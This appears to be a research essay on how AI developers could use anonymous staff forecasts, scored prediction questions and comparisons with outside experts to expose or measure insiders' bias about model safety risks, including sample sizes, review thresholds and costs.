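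| Will the company's next major model enter an outside organisation's computer system without permission? | 180 days after release | The company's incident log, and reports by affected organisations to the national cybersecurity agency | Three outside security specialists, by majority |
| Will an outside evaluator conclude that the company's next risk report understated a risk? | 31 December 2027 | The evaluator's published review | An academic with no ties to the company or the evaluator |
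| Will government testers get usable answers from the next major model to at least 8 of 10 forbidden questions about biological weapons? | 30 days after the testers get access | The testers' signed record of the answers | A second testing body, which grades the answers without knowing which model gave them |
| Will the company finish every safety test on its list of 1 February 2027, without dropping or shortening any? | 30 April 2027 | Time-stamped test logs | An outside auditor with direct access to the logs |

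"Yes" is bad news for the company in the first four questions and good news in the last. If "yes" were bad news in every question, somebody who habitually answers "no" would look like an optimist. The last question is about a deadline, the subject on which Google's employees were most biased.

The company would also need to settle some procedural details before anyone forecasts. If it releases no major model by the end of 2027, the questions about the next release should be void. Each judge should have a named substitute, a fee paid in advance and 30 days to decide. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Naming a person avoids arguments about definitions, but the answer then depends on that person's opinion and willingness to give it.

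Five questions illustrate the format but are too few to test a forecaster. At the rate calculated above, the company would need about 36 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly puts a risk at 30% from one who puts it at 50%. It could ask that many in a couple of years at five per quarter.

Many questions that people naturally ask would fail these requirements. "Will our next model be dangerous?" is a bad question, because it gives no date, does not say what counts as dangerous, and leaves the answer to whoever writes the next risk report. A better version would be:

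> Will the company's next major model, within 180 days of its public release, contribute to an incident that kills at least one person or causes at least $10 million in damage? The model "contributed" if at least two of three named outside investigators find that the incident would probably not have happened without it. The investigators will use court records, insurers' reports and the company's incident log.

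The new version of the question is narrower than the worry behind it, because it misses harm that takes a year to appear and harm that nobody traces back to the model. The event it asks about may also be rare enough to raise the problem of small probabilities, so the question should be asked alongside many others whose answers are less certain.

### When forecasters can change the result

Employees can influence the events they predict, and they may find it easier to influence whether an event is recorded than whether it happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious incident, but staff would report only half of such incidents. The question resolves "yes" 15% of the time. An employee who correctly puts the risk at 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.15, while a colleague who says 15% gets a better score of about 0.13. The scoring rewards the colleague for anticipating a cover-up. To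 avoid this, the questions above rely on outside reports, or at least on an outside judge with direct access to the logs.

Staff can also influence the outcomes they bet on. A team that has bet on finishing its safety tests by April may rush the last few, so the question doesn't count shortened tests. Delaying a release can push an incident past a fixed deadline without preventing it, so the incident questions set their deadline at 180 days after the release.

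Scores are also distorted when a warning succeeds. Suppose an employee gives the next model a 60% chance of breaking into an outside system. Managers take her seriously, find the weakness and repair it, and the risk falls to 10%. Her expected Brier score is now 0.34, while a complacent colleague who said 10% from the start, and had noticed nothing, has a better expected score of 0.09. Google's employees faced the same unfair result when they bet that a hire would not happen and executives responded by making it.

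Over time, the damage goes beyond one person's score. If the company acts on ten such warnings, about one incident will follow, and anyone who checks the record will see that her "60%" events happen 10% of the time. The usual correction for bias would be to read her next 60% as 10%. Managers who did this would stop acting on her warnings, and the next incident she warned about would then have the 60% chance she gave it.

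A company could ask for two forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe, one if it releases the model as planned and one if it makes repairs first, and score only the one whose condition came true. That is fairer to an employee who thinks the chance is 60% without repairs and 10% with them. But her 60% forecast will be scored only if managers release the model as planned despite her warning, and they will tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing.

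Choosing at random would remove this bias. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in markets meant to guide decisions, every option must have some chance of being chosen. A developer could responsibly toss a coin to decide which of two equally promising monitoring tools to install, but not to decide whether to repair a model that its own staff expect to break into other people's computers.

For serious risks, the company can score the warning by what an investigation finds. Before anyone repairs the model, an outside engineer could spend two weeks looking for the weakness the employee predicted. If the engineer finds it, the forecast was right, even if no incident follows. This works only when the employee can say what she thinks is wrong, but some of the best warnings may begin as a suspicion she can't yet explain.

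## Would anonymous forecasts at AI developers expose insider bias or reproduce it?

Anonymous forecasts would probably expose some insider bias and reproduce some. They should reveal doubts that employees are afraid to voice and failures that only a few people know about. They would also reproduce employees' sincere but mistaken beliefs about their own safeguards. Nobody has published evidence on which effect is larger at an AI developer, but a company could measure both by putting the same questions to named staff, anonymous staff and outsiders.

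### The case for exposure

Knowledge about a model's safety is scattered across a developer's staff. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher doesn't. Other people in the company know the rest, because developers keep some projects secret even from their own staff.

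Suppose twelve teams each run one safety test before a release, and five cut their tests short to meet the date. Each shortened test has an independent 5% chance of letting a serious flaw through. The chance that at least one flaw gets through is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Each of the five teams knows only about its own shortcut, so it forecasts 5%, and the other seven forecast zero. Management has twelve reports of completed tests and may also forecast zero.

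A plain poll would do little better, because the average answer is about 2%. A market could get much closer to 23% if each team with a shortcut to hide pushed the price up from where the last team left it. But each team would have to realise that other teams' problems, not its own, had caused the earlier rises. Asking staff about each test separately and combining the answers would be simpler.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Information. AIWI, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, cites an estimate that the policy had bound more than 500 former employees. In a letter that Computer Weekly reported in 2024, current and former staff asked AI companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and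 to an independent organisation.

A later public statement on the pace of AI development gives some idea of how many employees want anonymity. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, 267 of them without giving their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. The option to sign anonymously therefore increased the number of signatures by at most 31%. Most signatories were willing to be named, but signing a statement with a thousand colleagues is much safer than telling your own manager that the next release will go wrong.

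AI developers also employ people to find faults in their models. At Google, colleagues outside a project failed to correct its prediction market price, perhaps because few of them knew how the project was going. A safety researcher who has tested a model, by contrast, knows a good deal about it and isn't responsible for meeting a launch date. If the official risk assessment leaves out her doubts, an anonymous forecast could reveal them.

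### The case for reproduction

Someone who thinks a developer's strategy is reckless is unlikely to apply for a job there, and an employee who comes to think so may leave. An anonymous poll reaches only the people who remain. Many of them own shares, so they have a financial stake in the company even when their forecasts are anonymous.

Many safety questions also resemble the ones on which Google's employees were most biased, because staff control whether a test finishes on time or a safeguard works. Google's traders became less optimistic after the first year, but they had 270 questions in about two and a half years. At five questions a quarter, an AI developer would need more than thirteen years to ask that many.

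The argument from recruitment is weaker than it looks, since people can accept a company's strategy without expecting things to go well. An employee may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and have joined because she thinks a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. Her answers to general questions about AI would look pessimistic, but her optimism about her employer could make her forecasts for its next model far too hopeful.

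Two developers could check for insider bias by asking their staff to forecast the same risks for both companies' models. Suppose staff at each company put the chance of a serious incident at 5% for their own next model and 15% for the other company's. These forecasts conflict, so they can't all be right. Each group may have good reasons for confidence in its own model, which it knows better, but the pattern would give both boards reason to look more closely.

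### Some insiders are gloomier than outsiders

Insiders have recently estimated how much AI is speeding up AI research more accurately than some well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that evaluators at METR had not expected the substantial acceleration they later found at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in a document on its model Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz adds that people with inside information had been warning publicly for some time that the situation was grim.

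This is a good reason not to assume outsiders are right, but it is weaker evidence about whether insiders judge their own safeguards well. Buck and Anders report that some employees moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how their companies train models, while others found that confidential information made little difference.

Anonymity could make forecasts more optimistic. At a company where colleagues respect people who take the dangers of AI seriously, an employee may put the risk at 20% under her own name and 10% anonymously. If risk estimates fell when forecasts became anonymous, that would suggest employees had been exaggerating their concern to impress colleagues, while a rise would suggest they had been afraid to express it.

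### What others have proposed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the safety policies of twelve companies, records that xAI's policy promises to survey employees for their projections of AI developments. Contributors to online forums about AI safety have suggested that each developer publish a numerical estimate of the risk, such as a 3% chance that one of its own systems will kill more than a billion people within five years. Staff forecasts could then be compared with the official one. Critics replied that a candid company might lose customers or attract regulation while a less candid competitor avoided both.

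Others want public markets to make developers more transparent. They argue on the same forums that a public price could reveal what insiders know and alert policymakers. They acknowledge that it might also expose dangerous information, that staff may behave differently if they expect leaks, and that insiders could profit from what they know. One critic objected more broadly that better forecasts may mainly help whoever can act on them fastest, which may not be the public.

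In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) ask AI developers and philanthropists to fund public prediction markets on AI's abilities and its effects on jobs. Long-term contracts attract few traders, so sponsors would pay people to post competitive bids and offers. According to the LessWrong post *Proposal*, the betting site Polymarket was spending an average of $17,000 a day on such payments across its markets, or about $6 million a year.

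Fradkin and colleagues' own standards, though, would exclude most of the questions that matter here. They want contracts to resolve on data that will keep being published in the same form, and they reject anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. That rules out a developer's record of its own security incidents, though not employment statistics. A reader who trades on such markets added that a few sponsors with similar views can produce a price that implies confidence but contains no new information. An internal market among like-minded colleagues has the same weakness.

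*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast particular disasters, and regulators would pause development if the probability of one was high enough. The pause would end once the forecast probability of disaster if development resumed had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck suggests developers could also run internal markets in which employees receive money they must use to trade.

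Compulsory trading would prevent the low participation seen at Google and bring in employees who aren't interested in betting. But it would not make them disagree with each other, and some would trade at random to get it over with.

Abaluck thinks companies might hide information from the forecasting models, and proposes heavy penalties for doing so. Anonymous staff forecasts could help reveal this, because employees may know what their company has hidden. If employees thought a disaster was much more likely than the models predicted, regulators would have a reason to ask what information the models had not been given.

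### A test with three groups

A developer can separate strategic from sincere optimism by comparing three groups:

- Staff who answer under their own names, which managers can see.
- Staff whose names only an outside administrator knows, or nobody at all.
- Outsiders with relevant expertise, no shares in the company and the same briefing as the staff.

The company randomly assigns employees to the first two groups, so that on average the groups differ only in whether their members are named. Surveys of AI researchers already use random assignment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey describes how the organisers randomly gave respondents different questions, and different wordings of some questions.

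Everybody answers at the same time, before discussing the questions. The administrator should also record who declines. If 90% of the anonymous group answers but only 60% of the named group does, the refusals are evidence of fear, and the two groups' averages are no longer strictly comparable.

Suppose the questions are about safety problems of moderate size, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission. On average, named staff give the bad outcome a 5% chance, anonymous staff 12% and outsiders 15%, but it happens in 25% of cases. Named staff are therefore 20 points too optimistic and anonymous staff 13. The 7-point difference is the estimate of strategic optimism.

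Outsiders avoid only 3 of the remaining 13 points. Everyone shares the other 10, which may reflect a flaw in the briefing, a general tendency to underestimate such problems or bad luck. Employees' sincere bias could easily be larger than 3 points, because staff know things that no briefing contains. If an unbiased employee with that knowledge would have said 20%, anonymous staff were 8 points too optimistic because of who they are, and their extra knowledge offset 5 of those points in the comparison with outsiders.

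A company that writes the briefing alone can pass its own optimism on to the outsiders, so they should be able to ask for documents and interview employees. Developers have allowed similar access before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information. In its later investigation of Anthropic, METR received the company's internal forecasts of how a future model would perform.

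### How many people and questions it needs

The company could learn the effect of anonymity within a week, because it can compare 5% with 12% without waiting for outcomes, but it would need enough people. If individual employees' average forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points and each staff group has 70 people, the 7-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

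The 3-point gap between anonymous staff and outsiders is much harder to measure. With 20 outsiders, its standard error is 2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 110 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, though 20 outsiders are enough to detect a large one.

Outcomes take longest. Using the same 20 to 1 standard as before, and assuming that the outcome really does happen 25% of the time, the company would need this many independent questions on average:

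| Forecast to compare with a true rate of 25% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Named staff, 5% | 13 |
| Anonymous staff, 12% | 47 |
| Outsiders, 15% | 89 |

About 100 questions would be a sensible target, but the 13 points that remain under anonymity would still have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Forecasts about the same model also tend to be wrong together. If the outcomes of the five questions asked each quarter have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 140 questions to learn as much as it would from 100 independent ones.

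At five questions a quarter, that takes seven years, and the staff and the models will have changed by then. Four developers that asked the same questions about their own models could finish in less than two years if their outcomes were not strongly related. However, they would learn about the average bias at the four companies, which may be quite different from the bias at any one of them.

### What other results would mean

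The example is only one of several patterns that a developer might find.

| Named staff | Anonymous staff | Outsiders | How often it happened | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 24% | 25% | Staff knew the risk and were afraid to state it |
| 5% | 6% | 23% | 25% | Staff were sincerely optimistic, or did not believe they were anonymous |
| 5% | 6% | 7% | 25% | Everybody relied on the same misleading evidence, or was unlucky |
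| 22% | 23% | 10% | 24% | Staff knew something that the outsiders did not |
| 22% | 23% | 10% | 10% | Staff were sincerely too pessimistic |
| 22% | 11% | 11% | 11% | Staff exaggerated their worries under their own names |

A company could make a serious mistake in reading the second row by concluding that its employees have nothing to fear when they are actually too frightened to trust the survey. It should ask the anonymous group whether they think management could trace their answers. If people who say no give much higher forecasts than people who say yes, the promise of anonymity has probably failed.

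Staff and outsiders can also give the same average forecast when one group's forecasts are more useful. Suppose both groups put the chance of a bad outcome at 12% on average, but staff say 30% for the questions that turn out badly and 6% for the rest, while outsiders say 12% every time. The staff know which problems to worry about, and a company that looked only at the averages would miss this, the most valuable part of their forecasts.

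### Who should receive the forecasts

The administrator should send the same figures at the same time to the executive who signs the official risk assessment, the directors who oversee safety, and an outside evaluator. If the product's managers got them first, they could explain them away before anyone else saw them, which is roughly how optimism gets into official forecasts.

The company's lawyers shouldn't control the process either. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI ran its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. Lawyers will need to check whether a forecast is inside information, but they can do that without deciding whether the board sees it.

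Reports that developers already send to regulators could include a page comparing the official forecast with the anonymous one. California's SB 53 requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally, as Buck and Anders mention.

### What should trigger a review

A review is worth its cost when the forecast probability of the incident, multiplied by the chance that the review prevents it and by the harm, exceeds what the review costs. The threshold is therefore

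$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of the review}}{\text{chance that it prevents the incident} \times \text{harm}}$$

Suppose a two-week review costs a developer $20 million in delayed sales and would prevent half of the incidents it looks for, and an incident would do $1 billion of harm. The review is then worth its cost if the probability of an incident is above 4%. This calculation should include all harm to the public, because a company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high.

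If the harm is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.004%. Polls can't distinguish 0.004% from 0.04%, so it makes little sense to wait for a staff forecast to exceed the threshold. The company should review the worst risks before every major release, whatever its employees forecast, and use forecasts to decide which smaller problems need extra attention.

Abaluck gives a 10% chance of human extinction within a year as an example of a risk that calls for immediate regulatory action, and leaves lower thresholds for separate analysis. A company should act long before its staff's forecasts reach 10%. He also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of several risks, which could produce many false alarms. If each of twenty questions has an independent 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

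For problems of the billion-dollar kind, a developer could start a review when any of these happens:

- The anonymous average reaches 4%.
- The anonymous average is at least twice the official forecast and at least 2 points above it.
- At least five of the 70 anonymous forecasters say 30% or more, and give the administrator a reason that she can pass on.

The last condition protects the few people who have seen a bad test result. If five say 40% and the other 65 say 1%, the average is 3.8%, just too low to start a review by itself. Five people could also work together to delay a release they dislike, so they should have to give reasons, and reaching the threshold should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

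Once the company has enough results, it should adjust the thresholds for known bias. In the example, anonymous staff forecast 12% when the true rate was 25%, so the true odds were about 2.4 times the odds they gave. If that pattern held, staff would forecast about 1.7% when the true risk was 4%. The directors should write down the rules before anybody forecasts, because they will be under great pressure to raise the threshold once a release is waiting.

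### What outsiders can be told

A developer could most safely publish a record of resolved questions, giving for each the official forecast, the anonymous average, the number of people who answered and the outcome. It could also publish how often the forecasts led to a review and what the reviews changed. Readers could then judge the forecasters without learning about unreleased products.

Live forecasts are more sensitive. A probability by itself gives a competitor little help in building a model, although AI companies have argued that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets, as The Information reported. It might help an attacker more, because malicious users would learn where to try from a published forecast that one of a model's biological safeguards has a 40% chance of failing. Government testers should therefore see that figure first, and the public should see it after the developer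 fixes the safeguard. Publishing live forecasts would also give employees with shares another reason to make reassuring forecasts.

A company that removes information can at least disclose the removal. In its November 2026 work on Anthropic, METR could state whether its conclusions depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An administrator could do the same with staff forecasts, for example by reporting that two of ten questions were secret and that forecasters were too optimistic on both.

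Written rules about disclosure would protect employees too. According to a letter reported by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI accused of mishandling sensitive information, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Employees should know exactly what they may tell the outside group before they talk to it.

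### Is it worth more than a plain anonymous survey?

A plain survey is cheap. AIWI runs one for staff at six large AI companies. The core part takes five minutes and the extended part takes ten. If 140 employees each spent fifteen minutes on a survey, their time would cost about $7,000 at $200 an hour.

The AIWI survey covers concerns and obstacles to raising them, so it would not produce forecasts. AIWI also has to check whether respondents are employees, partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may worry a cautious employee. A developer that issued single-use codes would not need such checks.

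The full test costs much more. In this rough estimate for one quarter with five questions, the staff spend an hour on the briefing and ten minutes on each question:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 140 employees, just under two hours each | $51,000 |
| 20 outsiders, ten hours each | $40,000 |
| Administrator and judges | $60,000 |
| Total | $151,000 |

A thorough briefing could more than double that. METR's investigation of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. That is roughly 1,100 hours, or $220,000 at the same rate, although METR took no payment from Anthropic.

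AI models may become a cheaper substitute for some of the outsiders. The models own no shares and can answer hundreds of questions. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best models forecast about as well as the median public participant in a forecasting comparison, but worse than superforecasters. The developer would have to run other companies' models in a secure environment to keep its secrets from competitors. Before relying on the models, it should check their forecasts against those of human outsiders.

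A sensible company would start by adding forecasts to an ordinary survey and asking a random half of respondents to sign their names. Unlike a fully anonymous survey, this would show within days whether names change the answers, at almost no extra cost. If the gap is large, managers have frightened their staff and should deal with that without waiting years for the outcomes. If it is small, the company still needs the outsiders and the scored questions to find out whether its employees are right.
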